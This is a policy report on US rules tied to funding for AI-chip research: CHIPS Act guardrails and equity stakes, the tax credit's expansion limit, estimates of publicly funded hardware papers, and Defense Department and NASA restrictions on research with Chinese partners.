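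Unlike the guardrails, which apply to the company, these terms apply to the invention. If a start-up took research money to develop a new memory chip, the terms would cover the project's inventions and might stop the start-up from selling them to a Chinese buyer. If the start-up also funded its own project on photonic chips with a Chinese university, the statutory clawback wouldn't apply, though export controls still might.

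Commerce can add stricter terms to individual research awards and may have done so, but neither its July announcement nor GAO's audit mentions a limit on joint research with foreign partners. The existing guardrails also cover some companies that receive research money. GlobalFoundries won a factory award in 2024, so both guardrails already applied to it when it signed its research award. The July start-ups have no factory award that would bring them under the guardrails.

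Even rules about inventions may be hard to apply to some future awards. In April 2026 Commerce began offering to invest in companies without requiring them to spend the money on particular research projects. If a company puts the money into its general budget, Commerce has no funded project to attach conditions to, and it would be hard to show which inventions resulted from the money. Commerce would have to write conditions that bind the whole company, or settle for terms about money and shares.

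### What the government can require as a shareholder

Each of the seven July companies must give the Department of Commerce a minority, non-controlling stake, which the department says is meant to improve the return to taxpayers. The three companies with final awards in GAO's audit are also giving Commerce equity, on terms that GAO withheld as proprietary.

Shareholders normally vote on matters such as the election of directors and the sale of the company. Directors and managers decide which research to do, whom to do it with and what to publish. A minority shareholder can't overrule them unless a contract gives it special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. Owning shares therefore doesn't by itself let the government end a research partnership or hold back a paper, so it would have to write that power into the award or the share agreement. Some awards give Commerce warrants, which are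 rights to buy shares later and usually carry no votes until the holder uses them.

The government may still have informal influence. A company that hopes for another award or needs an export licence has reason to listen when the government, as one of its larger shareholders, complains about a Chinese partner. This pressure is hard to measure and depends on who is in office.

In August 2025, Commerce gave up some of its conditions on Intel's factory awards in exchange for 9.9% of the company, a stake then worth $8.9 billion. It removed the remaining construction milestones and agreed to treat the projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.9 billion on eligible costs, which Intel had already done. This left Commerce with less say over what Intel builds. Intel described the government's stake as passive, with no seat on the board. According to GAO, the shares were worth $44.6 billion by July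 2026.

The ten-year limit on expansion comes from the statute, which contains no general waiver, so the amendment should not have released Intel from it. It is less clear whether the technology clawback still applies, because it lasts only for the term written into the award. Treating the projects as complete could shorten that term, depending on how the agreement defines it.

### The condition in the tax credit

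Companies that claim the semiconductor investment tax credit can also come under an expansion limit. The credit originally covered 25% of the cost of qualifying property in a plant that makes chips or chipmaking machinery. Congress raised the rate to 35% for property that enters service after 2025. Construction must begin by the end of 2026.

In return, for ten years after the property enters service, the company must avoid significant transactions that materially expand its chipmaking capacity in a country of concern. If the company breaks this rule, its tax for that year rises by the full value of the credits it has claimed, which is called recapture. The company can avoid recapture by abandoning the transaction within 45 days of being notified.

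Orrick's *CHIPS Act* (2022), a law firm's guide for companies, describes the restriction as similar but not identical to the expansion limit on factory awards. For example, one period starts with the award and the other when the property enters service, so a company that takes both kinds of support may be bound for more than ten years in total. Companies asked for a single period, but Commerce replied that Congress had set the term.

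The credit has no equivalent of the technology clawback. A chipmaker that claims the credit but takes no award can do joint research with a Chinese company without losing it, as long as the chipmaker complies with export controls.

Recapture can still be a stronger deterrent than losing an award, because the credits can be worth more. TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in the United States, according to Cytera. If half of that qualified at the 35% rate, the credit would be worth about $29 billion, nearly as much as the $31.7 billion in direct funding that Commerce has awarded to all 24 companies in the factory programme. The credit can also reach more companies, because eligible companies don't have to compete for it. It offers little to companies that only design chips, because they don't build factories.

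### Who has taken the money

Most of the leading manufacturers of AI chips have factory awards, including Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced processors. Micron and SK hynix, which make high-bandwidth memory, also have awards. Nearly 40% of the first 40 projects were for leading-edge logic chips, according to GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025). Both guardrails therefore apply to much of the industry that makes AI hardware, including companies based in Taiwan and South Korea.

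The published awards show no factory or research money going to Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom, or to Google and Amazon, which design AI chips for their own data centres. The factory programme pays for buildings and equipment, so it had little to offer these companies, which have other firms make their chips. But design firms do more than half of private chip R&D, so the guardrails don't cover a large part of the industry's research.

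Working with a recipient doesn't bring a chip designer under the guardrails. Nvidia doesn't have to follow them, for example, even though TSMC does when it makes Nvidia's chips. Investing in a recipient doesn't bring the investor under them either, unless it controls the company. Nvidia is an investor in SandboxAQ, according to Reuters' *Trump Administration Pivots to Buying Stakes in Critical Sectors* (2026), but the statutory guardrails wouldn't apply to Nvidia even if it owned all of SandboxAQ, because SandboxAQ's $500 million is research money.

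## Who pays for the published research on new kinds of AI hardware?

Governments probably support between 50% and 85% of the published papers on photonic, neuromorphic and other new AI hardware. Nobody seems to have counted these papers directly, so this estimate relies on studies of AI software and of science in general. Inside American chip companies, the federal government funds less than 1% of R&D. The government share of published papers is far higher because those companies pay for most chip research and publish very little of it.

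### How researchers count funders

Most scientific papers include a note thanking their funders and often giving a grant number. Databases of papers copy the funders' names from these notes. Researchers then match the names to organisations, sort the organisations by country or type, and count the papers each one supported.

Matching funder names to organisations is hard because authors write the same funder's name in dozens of ways. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai, 2026) started from 7.4 million different names in Web of Science, a large commercial database. Software grouped near-identical spellings, compared them with lists of known organisations and looked for acronyms such as NSF. People then reviewed the unmatched names that appeared more than 1,000 times. The study found a likely match for only 1.9 million of the names, but those made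 up 72% of all mentions of funders.

A few acknowledgements can illustrate who funds this research, but not what is typical. In *Metadevices that compute* (2026), a paper on neuromorphic photonics by Hadia, Pestourie and colleagues, two authors thank the NSF and the federal institute for biomedical imaging, and a third thanks an internal project at his own research foundation. A list of federal chip programmes would not include the biomedical institute.

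Three grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main state funder of basic research, supported a 2021 paper in *Science*, according to NSFC's *Chinese scholars made progress on a novel homogeneous transistor-memory device* (2021). The paper describes neuromorphic hardware made from two-dimensional materials, in which the same kind of device serves as transistor and memory. Two more NSFC grants supported a memristor that works in fluid, described in NSFC's *Scientists Developed Fluidic Memristor with Diverse Neuromorphic Functions* (2023). A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, which makes it a good candidate for imitating nerve cells.

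*Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (Miao, Larivière and colleagues, 2023) covers 12.8 million papers from 2009 to 2018 in the natural sciences, medicine and engineering. When a paper has funders from several countries, the study divides the credit according to each country's share of the grants listed. If a paper lists three Chinese grants and one American grant, China gets three quarters of the credit and the United States one quarter.

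This method treats a $50,000 grant and a $5 million grant as equal. Miao and colleagues call that a major caveat, but they probably had no alternative, because no worldwide record of grant sizes exists.

To estimate the reach of rules tied to public funding, it is often more useful to know whether a paper had any public grant than how much public money it received. A small grant can bring conditions for the work it pays for, even if a company covered most of the cost. Counting papers with public grants can therefore give a rough idea of how many projects such rules might affect, which dollar totals can't, but it doesn't show how much of each project the rules would cover.

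### Where the counts go wrong

Authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder. In October 2022, a group at a German university published a paper on memristors for neuromorphic computing and thanked the Carl Zeiss Foundation, a private body, for funding. Five weeks later, *Author Correction* (Park, Spetzler and colleagues, 2022) added the German Research Foundation, which distributes public money. A count based on the first version would have listed the paper as privately funded.

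Authors are also less likely to name government laboratories, charities and companies as funders, according to Miao and colleagues. Engineers at Intel and physicists at national laboratories have little reason to acknowledge their employers for paying their salaries. Papers that name no funder therefore include some paid for entirely by companies and some by governments.

Databases then miss some of the funders that authors do name. Dalsgaard and colleagues compared their Web of Science results with the full text of 250 papers. The results included 73% of the funders, compared with 64% for OpenAlex and 60% for Dimensions. Of the funders listed in the Web of Science results, 96% were correct. Those results included at least one correct funder for 98% of the papers but the complete list for only 54%. If the data show only private funders for a paper, there is a fair chance that a public one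 is missing.

An older study, *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (Hopkins and colleagues, 2016), was more encouraging. The researchers read the acknowledgements in 7,510 British cancer papers by hand and found that Web of Science had captured about 93% of the funding data. That may not hold for chip research, where a single paper can list agencies from several countries.

Funding records are less consistent for conference papers, and chip engineers present a lot of their work at conferences. Web of Science began recording funders in 2008, but *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas, 2016) found consistent coverage only for journal articles and reviews. *Understanding the Global Semiconductor R&D Landscape*, a proposal by Khan, Ahn and colleagues for a study of chip research, lists three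 conferences among the publications worth tracking, including VLSI and Hot Chips. A count limited to journals probably gives too much weight to university work on materials and too little to company engineering.

Most of these errors hide public money, but they hide company money too. The missing conference papers probably make the public share look larger than it is. No simple correction would fix all of these problems.

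### Who writes the chip papers

Several organisations have counted chip papers by the authors' countries, which is much easier than counting them by funder. In *The state of global chip research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found about 475,000 papers on chip design and fabrication from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 34% had an author at a Chinese institution, 18% at a European one and 15% at an American one.

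Official US statistics differ. The National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025) counted 91,631 semiconductor papers in 2023 and credited 42% to China, 11% to India and 6% to the United States. American output had fallen 31% from its 2018 peak. The total passed 100,000 in 2024, and China's share reached 44%, according to NCSES's *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026).

ETO has since replaced its figures. Its current table covers 2019 to 2024 and is about a fifth the size of the earlier count.

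| Count | Years | Papers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, earlier version | 2018–2023 | about 475,000 | 34% | 15% |
| ETO, current version | 2019–2024 | about 95,000 | 22% | 13% |
| National Science Board | 2023 | 91,631 | 42% | 6% |

The 95,000 figure is calculated from ETO's country totals and percentages. Under the Board's definition, the world published almost as many semiconductor papers in one year as ETO now finds in six.

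The American share differs partly because the two organisations count joint papers differently. ETO gives each country full credit for any paper with at least one of its authors, while the Board divides the credit among the authors' countries. About half of American semiconductor papers have a foreign co-author, so dividing the credit lowers the American figure. But even if every joint paper had as many foreign authors as American ones, full credit would raise the American share only from 6% to about 9%.

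The rest must come mostly from how each source defines chip research. The Board included papers tagged with any of 89 topics that have "semiconductors" in their names, which takes in a good deal of physics and materials science, while ETO looks for papers on chip design and fabrication. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that the project corrected authors' affiliations, changed how it sorts papers into fields, and dropped Web of Science as a source. Dropping that source removed only about 7% of papers across all fields, so the new sorting is a likelier reason for the collapse in chip papers, although the announcement doesn't discuss chips.

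Some well-known findings no longer hold after the change. In ETO's earlier version, half of the most-cited tenth of chip papers had Chinese authors and 22% had American ones. In the current version, the share is 18% for each country. The earlier version listed 160,852 Chinese papers and 71,688 American ones, figures reprinted in the Vivekananda International Foundation's *Global Trends on Chip Design and Fabrication-Related Research*. That is more than twice as many, consistent with the headline of a March 2025 *Nature* article, *China research on next-generation computer chips is double the US output*. In the current table, China has 1.7 papers for each American one. China leads on quantity in every count, but the size of its lead, and whether it leads on quality, depend on the definition.

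These counts do not show who paid for the research. American institutions take part in somewhere between a sixteenth and a seventh of the world's published chip research, which limits what American funding conditions could achieve. American and Chinese authors wrote nearly 27,000 semiconductor papers together from 2002 to 2024, more than authors from any other pair of countries, and each of those papers may fall under both governments' conditions.

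Companies publish little of this research. The ten companies with the most papers in ETO's current table published 1,328 in six years, or about 1.4% of the total. Samsung had 275 and Intel 154, while Nvidia and TSMC aren't in the top ten. Companies' papers are cited often, and more than a third of Samsung's and Intel's are among the most-cited tenth. But companies publish few papers relative to the amount of R&D they do. American semiconductor manufacturers did $29 billion of R&D on nanotechnology in 2022 alone, according to the National Science Board.

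In its notes on the data, ETO warns that companies and armed forces may never publish some of their research, and that it has no way of knowing how much. The publicly funded share of papers therefore can't be taken as the publicly funded share of all chip research.

### What studies of AI software papers found

Two recent studies counted the funders of AI papers. Both cover AI software rather than AI hardware, but they are the closest comparison based on measured data.

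*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,517 papers from eight AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. The papers are about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A language model, GPT-4o mini, read the papers and identified the type of funder for 998 of them. Of these, 848 had government support, 291 had corporate support and 102 had support from foundations. The study gives the government share as 85.5%, although 848 out of 998 is 85.0%.

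Only 150 of the 998 papers had no government support, so at least 141 of the 291 papers with company money also had government money. A condition on public grants could therefore apply to nearly half of these company-supported papers, and possibly more.

The 85% figure covers only papers with a funder on record, which could easily differ from the 5,519 without one. The true share with government support could be anywhere from 13%, if none of those 5,519 papers had it, to 98%, if all of them did.

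Many of the funders may be missing because the model failed to find them in the papers, as it sometimes did with the number of graphics processors. When the team checked the model's work on 312 papers, people found that number in 172 and the model found it in only 116.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) has much better coverage of funders. It covers 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and takes its funding data from Scopus, another large database. Of the papers from 2018 to 2022, 61% named a funder, four times the rate Hao and colleagues found at a partly overlapping set of conferences.

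Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry funded 10% of the 2018–2022 papers, public or non-profit bodies alone funded 51%, and 39% named no funder. The 10% presumably includes any papers with both kinds of funding, so the share with some public or non-profit support could be as high as 61%. Industry's share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

Their method probably understates the role of companies. They reviewed every funder with more than ten papers by hand and identified 216 companies. For rarer names, they used software to search only for variants of those 216, so they would have missed a start-up that funded two or three papers. Acknowledgements also leave out most of what companies spend on their own staff. At the machine learning conferences, 53% of papers named no funder at all, and some of those surely came from company laboratories.

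### A range for new hardware

Research on new hardware is large enough to count separately. ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research* lists 28 large, fast-growing clusters of papers closely related to chips, on subjects including neuromorphic computing and photonics. They come from a map that groups papers into nearly 86,000 clusters by how often they cite each other.

The same map shows the leading funders of each cluster, according to ETO's *Introducing latest Map of Science enhancements*. ETO's *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters* uses this feature for research that combines AI and biology, and reports that NSFC was the top funder worldwide. A similar search for photonic chips would be useful, but a ranking of funders wouldn't give the share of papers with public support, because one paper can appear under several funders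 and the ranking leaves out papers that name none.

Studies of research on new hardware have mostly not counted funders. In *A Bibliometric Review of Neuromorphic Computing and Spiking Neural Networks*, Pritchard, Wicenec and colleagues (2023) surveyed 22 years of papers and set out to analyse authors, journals, institutions, countries and topics, but not funders.

Yong-Yeol Ahn, a data scientist who worked on the study by Miao and colleagues, came closer to an answer in a short summary of research on possible successors to CMOS, the standard silicon transistor technology. He started from the key papers cited in a 2022 industry roadmap and looked at the newer papers that cite them. China overtook the United States as the leader in these newer papers over about a decade. It also led in the two fastest-growing areas, one of which was transistors made from two-dimensional materials. Ahn also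 found that Chinese and American funders supported the same number of the most disruptive papers in 2010, but Chinese funders supported four times as many in 2020. That comparison covers all of science, though, and he doesn't say what share of the research on the new devices was publicly funded.

Without a direct count for papers on new AI hardware, the best available estimate combines figures for AI papers in general and assumes that hardware papers follow the same pattern. About 61% of AI conference papers named a funder, and about 85% of the AI papers with a known type of funder had government support.

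- If the papers that name no funder had no public money, the public share is 61% × 85%, or about 52%.
- If those papers had public money as often as the others, it is about 85%.

In 2018, 65% of the papers that Miao and colleagues studied named a funder. Using that figure for science in general would make the lower end 55% instead of 52%.

The true figure could still fall outside this range, because hardware differs from software in ways that could raise or lower it. Chinese authors write a large part of the chip literature, and across all the fields that Miao and colleagues studied, 82% of Chinese papers named a funder. Laboratory work on materials also needs equipment that a university group can rarely afford without a grant. But some hardware papers come from companies that have no reason to list a funder. A public share somewhat above half seems a safe guess, and 85% looks high but not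 impossible.

The same data can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the reach of American rules. Miao and colleagues found that 24% of all American papers, and 37% of those with any funder, had some foreign funding, which implies that about 65% of American papers named a funder. If chip papers are typical and acknowledgements are reasonably complete, a rule attached to every federal grant would reach at most about 65% of American chip papers. Americans take part in 6% to 15% of the world's chip papers, so the limit is between 4% and 10% of the worldwide total. The real figure would be lower because some of the funders are private or foreign.

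### When companies and governments pay together

Consortia fund some university chip research by pooling money from several companies and sometimes from government agencies. The best-known American example is the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which lost its CHIPS Act award in 2025. Its member companies pay for research that they all want but none would fund alone, and agencies such as DARPA have shared the cost of some of its programmes.

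SRC has argued for more joint funding as it becomes harder to improve chips by shrinking their parts. In I-Connect007's *Semiconductor Industry Sets Out Research Needed to Advance Emerging Technologies*, it called on industry, government and academia to "double down" on their resources. SRC was building research programmes, with support from SIA, in areas such as advanced packaging and communications.

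Consortia make acknowledgement counts less reliable. If chip companies and DARPA jointly pay for a grant through SRC, the professor who receives it may acknowledge only SRC. SRC is a non-profit organisation, so under the definitions that Gnewuch and Ruas used, the paper would join the public and non-profit group even if companies had provided all the money. A researcher who classified SRC as industry would instead miss DARPA's contribution.

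The rules a professor must follow depend on the agreement for that particular programme and on whether the agency passed its own conditions on to the universities. The classification makes no difference to the professor, so two papers with identical acknowledgements could easily come under different rules.

### Company patents that build on public research

Public money can also matter to research that companies pay for themselves, because their engineers read published papers. One way to measure this is to check who funded the papers a patent cites. If a company patents a photonic processor and cites an NSF-funded paper on optical switches, the patent builds to some extent on public research.

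Khan and colleagues propose to combine data on papers and funders with a set of more than 7 million American patents, and to trace how chip technologies such as advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory move from research into products. Ahn's group has already built a tool that maps papers and patents together by the similarity of their texts. Neither group reports what share of chip patents build on publicly funded papers.

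Such a figure would contain all the errors in the funding data and some new ones. A patent may cite a paper that had little to do with the invention, or fail to cite one that inspired it. Companies also keep some inventions secret instead of patenting them. Khan and colleagues note that chip firms don't publicise their research plans, for fear of helping competitors.

Even if public money paid for a very high share of this research, funding conditions wouldn't reach much further. Reading a publicly funded paper doesn't bind a company to the grant's terms, so it can use the ideas with any partner the law allows. But if the company licenses a patented invention from the university, the terms of the original grant may limit what the university can license and to whom.

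## What rules come with a university research grant?

Federal grants restrict whom a university laboratory can work with far more than what it can publish. Nearly every agency requires researchers to disclose their foreign ties, and Defense Department and NASA funding also bars work with certain Chinese partners. Clauses that let an official hold back a paper are rare in grants and appear mostly in contracts, in which the government buys a particular piece of work.

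| Condition | Trigger | Who must comply | Duration | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of foreign ties | Application for federal research money | Lead researchers and their university | Until the award ends | Nothing, but requires full disclosure |
| Ban on malign foreign talent programmes | Application for federal research money | Lead researchers | Until the award ends | Membership of certain recruitment schemes |
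| Defense Department risk review | Selection for a fundamental research award | Lead researchers | Looks back five years | Sometimes collaboration |
| Ban on listed foreign partners | Defense Department money for fundamental research | University and lead researchers, on the funded project | Until the award ends | Collaboration |
| Wolf Amendment | NASA money | Whoever spends it | Until the award ends | Two-way collaboration with China |
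| Approval before publication | Some Defense Department contracts | Contractor and subcontractors | No fixed end | Publication |
| Controlled unclassified information | Handling protected government information | Whoever holds it under the agreement | Until the government lifts the control | Sharing and publication |
| Public access | Publication of a federally funded paper | Authors and their university | From publication | Nothing, but requires free access |

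### Disclosure and talent programmes

The disclosure rules come mainly from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021, in the last week of his first term. The Biden administration agreed with its premise and issued guidance for carrying it out, according to *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown. Applicants must list their jobs, affiliations and research funding, at home and abroad. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research security programme, which includes cybersecurity and staff training.

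NSPM-33 requires researchers to disclose foreign partnerships but doesn't forbid them. A professor who spends each summer at a laboratory in Shanghai can comply by reporting it to the funding agency, which may then find that a stricter rule applies.

A stricter rule in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that contains the CHIPS Act, bars research awards to people in malign foreign talent recruitment programmes. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, reprints the legal definition in its guide for grant reviewers. The programme must offer something of value, such as pay, research money or an honorary title, in return for conduct such as passing on unpublished data without permission, recruiting other scientists or hiding the arrangement from an employer. Agreeing to a contract that the scientist can hardly ever leave also counts. The sponsor must be a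 country of concern such as China, an organisation based in one, or an institution or programme on a Defense Department list, which includes China's Thousand Talents Plan.

The Defense Department must check every year that the people working on its projects haven't joined such a programme. If a lead researcher left one within the past five years, the department can still fund the project but has to deal with the risk first.

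### The Defense Department's reviews and lists

In 2023 the department told all its branches to review the security risks of the fundamental research projects they select for funding. Fundamental research here means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The reviews examine "covered individuals", the people who contribute significantly to a project and are essential to it, such as the professor in charge. Most doctoral students are not covered individuals, even if they do much of the laboratory work.

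The reviewers separate ties that rule out an award from ties that only require precautions. The main prohibition concerns foreign institutions on the Section 1286 list, named after a section of the 2019 defence authorisation act. Congress has barred the department from paying universities to do fundamental research with these institutions. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for a particular award in the interest of national security.

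The Department of War updated its Section 1286 list in July 2026, and it now names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Many do research relevant to chips. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes Fudan University, Xidian University, the University of Science and Technology of China, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with its Institute of Microelectronics and Institute of Computing Technology. The only part of Tsinghua University listed is a centre for security studies, and Peking University isn't listed.

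The ban covers only joint research identified in the funding proposal. If a professor has a Defense Department grant for photonic chips and a separate, privately funded memory project with colleagues at Fudan, the ban doesn't apply to the memory project. The share of research the ban covers is therefore close to the share the department funds.

The risk review covers all of a lead researcher's work over the previous five years. Money from China, certain foreign patents and papers written with someone at a listed institution all require mitigation, meaning steps to reduce the risk, which the department decides case by case. The department judges past ties by the lists in force on the day of the review, so a 2023 paper with a Fudan co-author would count in a 2026 review even if Fudan had been listed only in 2026. Co-authorship by itself is not a reason to refuse an award. The review probably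 makes researchers cautious about Chinese co-authors even in work that the department doesn't fund.

### The January 2026 measures

In January 2026 the Department of War tightened its policy on fundamental research. It barred awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, according to *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. It also ordered more spot checks, a shared database of risk reviews, and work on software to continuously monitor researchers' foreign ties.

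The reviewers' guide that followed increased the number of relevant lists from four to 13, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Universities may not spend Defense Department money on fundamental research that involves anyone on these lists or uses their equipment. The lists include the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations subject to special export licensing, and a list of Chinese semiconductor companies. A group with Defense Department money for optical chips presumably couldn't test them on equipment from Huawei, which is on the Entity List.

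The ban on working with Section 1286 institutions is law, but most of this extension is department policy, which a later administration could withdraw without asking Congress. None of these measures requires a university to submit its papers for approval.

### NASA and China

The Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011 and renews every year, bars NASA from two-way cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. Exceptions need authorisation from Congress and certification by the FBI, according to *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The rule also binds researchers funded by NASA. It is broader than the Section 1286 ban because it applies even if the Chinese partner isn't on any list.

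The committee said the collaboration behind a 2025 paper on mathematical models of decision-making might have broken the amendment. Researchers at two American and two Chinese universities wrote the paper with support from NASA, the Army and the Navy. The amendment probably matters little for AI hardware, because the semiconductor industry's consultants searched four agencies' budgets for chip research, and NASA's was not among them.

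### When the government can hold back a paper

The government does not review most university research before publication. A 1985 presidential directive, still in force, directs agencies not to restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides otherwise.

Contracts can be stricter than grants. In its long-standing form, the Defense Department's standard disclosure clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, bars contractors from releasing unclassified information about the work without written approval, which they must request at least ten business days before release. The clause exempts information that is already public and projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. Universities therefore try to get that determination before they sign the contract.

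A defence contractor whose contract includes a clause restricting publication must pass the clause on to its subcontractors. An engineering professor who designs part of a chip for a defence company may therefore need the Pentagon's approval to publish, even though the professor's agreement is with the company. Accepting such a limit can also end the project's exemption from export controls.

A separate set of rules protects controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but must be safeguarded under a law or government policy, such as technical data with military uses. Under Defense Department contracts, a university that holds such information must usually keep it on computers that meet 110 security requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Researchers can't publish the information until the government releases it. Fundamental research normally produces none, but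 a university chip project may need some from the government, such as the specifications of a radar.

The government requires most other funded papers to be made public. A 2022 White House memorandum told agencies to make papers from federally funded research free to read as soon as a journal publishes them, and gave agencies until the end of 2025 to put this into effect. Earlier policy had allowed a one-year delay.

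A professor with a Defense Department grant may be barred from developing a transistor with Fudan University on that project, but must make the resulting paper free for everyone to read, including people at Fudan. The ban still protects whatever the paper leaves out, but can do little to keep published ideas from China.

### Penalties

If an agency finds a forbidden tie before it makes an award, it can deny the award. If it finds one later, it can stop payments, end the award, or demand repayment of costs that the terms didn't allow. In serious cases, it can exclude a university or researcher from federal funding for a time.

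The False Claims Act can make a breach much more expensive. A university that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. Mayer Brown expects the risk to grow as agencies add more conditions, and advises universities to encourage staff to report problems internally.

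Settlements so far have been small for large universities. In 2023 the Justice Department announced that Stanford would pay $1.9 million over allegations that it failed to disclose foreign support for its researchers in grant proposals. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million for allegedly failing to meet cybersecurity requirements in Defense Department and NASA contracts. Either university would lose far more money if it lost access to future grants. No court found either university liable in these cases.

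Researchers can also be personally liable. *Landor* protects employees who never agreed to a funding condition, but researchers sign their own disclosures. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime, even if the person accepted no money.

### The House committee's count

*Fox in the Henhouse* also tried to measure how often researchers with Defense Department support work with China's military research system. The committee searched Dimensions, a commercial database of papers, for publications from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged the department's funding or other support and involved a Chinese organisation. It found about 1,400, linked to more than 300 grants.

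The committee's staff then researched the Chinese institutions and co-authors, mostly through Chinese-language sources. They connected just over 700 of the papers to what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. The full count of 1,400 includes work with any Chinese partner, though people sometimes quote it as the number of papers with that military connection.

The definition behind the 700 is broad. It includes military academies and state arms companies, but also large universities that China's defence industry agency helps to run, such as Shanghai Jiao Tong. Alloy research at Shanghai Jiao Tong therefore falls into the same category as work with the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology.

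At least one of the committee's examples is close to AI hardware. A 2025 paper on single-electron transistors and two-dimensional materials had funding from the US Air Force and Navy and authors from the National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. The committee did not give a separate total for chips.

A paper can be included in the count without having broken any rule. Congress first banned funded collaboration with institutions on the Section 1286 list in the defence act for fiscal 2025, and about three quarters of the two-year period had passed when the act became law. Many of the grants predated the act, and the committee acknowledged that journals can take months to publish a paper. Some of the Chinese partners weren't on the list. A paper may also acknowledge a grant that paid for only one author's part of the work.

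The true number of joint papers could be higher, because Dimensions misses many funders that authors name. The committee gave no total for papers with Defense Department support, so its figures can't show what proportion involved China.

The committee's findings about the department's own checks are better evidence of weak enforcement. The department did not monitor grants after awarding them, even when it had required precautions. Its branches didn't share risk assessments, and some security offices couldn't see their own branch's grant records. The department would therefore have had trouble knowing whether universities complied.

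The committee also objected that reviewers ignored most foreign students. It cited an Air Force-funded laboratory at Duke University that built a prototype "invisibility cloak" for microwaves in 2006. A Chinese doctoral student there encouraged a joint project with a Chinese laboratory, which the faculty approved. The student also allegedly passed on Duke's research without the university's knowledge. A review limited to senior researchers might well miss a similar case today.

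### The universities' reply and the 2026 audits

Universities have mostly responded to the committee's proposed remedies. The Association of American Universities (AAU) joined other groups in urging Congress to reject a bill by the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar. They argued that its definitions were broad enough to cover any agreement with any university in China. But the groups supported extending the existing ban on funded work with Section 1286 institutions. They therefore objected to penalising ties outside the funded project, while accepting that the government could attach conditions to the project itself.

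In August 2026, the Defense Department went beyond funded projects and ordered 30 universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with listed foreign institutions. The universities had until the end of the month to report back and end problematic partnerships. The department said those that didn't could lose eligibility for future federal research money. An official told the Associated Press that Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins were among the 30 (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*).

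Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told Hollingsworth that the council had helped create the first Section 1286 list and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. She also worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

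By October, all 30 universities had dealt with their ties to the foreign entities, according to the department's statement in *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). They had taken more than 80 actions to end relationships, or about three per university, including some with organisations that weren't on the list. The total is a poor measure of how much research stopped, because a terminated relationship could be an active laboratory project or a dormant exchange agreement.

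The audits show how much influence the government has over universities that depend on its money. The department got 30 universities to end partnerships within about two months, including partnerships that no list prohibited. Most chip companies would have much less reason to comply.

### Proposals to go further

Members of Congress have proposed extending the bans to research money from every agency. They have also proposed extending them to make researchers or whole universities ineligible because of partnerships outside the funded project.

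| Proposal | Money affected | What it would forbid or penalise | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Research Act | All federal science research money, with an extra rule for Defense Department money | Researchers' or universities' ties with "hostile foreign entities" | The House passed it in its 2026 defence bill, but the final act left it out |
| H.R. 5253 and S. 2755 | Federal money for university research | Funded collaboration with Section 1286 institutions and Chinese universities that do defence work | Introduced in September 2025 |
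| S. 4525 and H.R. 8901 | All federal research awards | Funded collaboration with listed entities | Introduced in May 2026 |
| Defence authorisation bill for 2027 | Defense Department money | Funded collaboration with certain foreign institutions, as now | Negotiators released the text on December 8, 2026 |

Moolenaar's SAFE Research Act would have had the greatest reach. A researcher who worked with a hostile foreign entity on a privately funded project could have lost federal money for everything else. A university could have lost Defense Department funding because of such a partnership in any department. It would have had to cut those ties for at least five years before regaining eligibility, according to COSSA's *ICYMI*, a notice from an association of social science groups. Agency heads could have granted waivers.

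The final defence act for 2026 also left out several related proposals. One would have barred lead researchers on defence projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years, according to the American Institute of Physics. Another, described by Mayer Brown, would have required universities to track some researchers after they left and report any later work with designated foreign entities. Congress instead extended the existing ban on funded collaboration for one year.

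H.R. 5253 and S. 2755, the House and Senate versions of the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, are narrower than the SAFE Research Act. They would forbid awards made specifically for joint fundamental research with the institutions concerned, but would not penalise a university for its other partnerships. Agencies could grant waivers if they gave Congress 30 days' notice, according to congress.wiki, a site that summarises bills.

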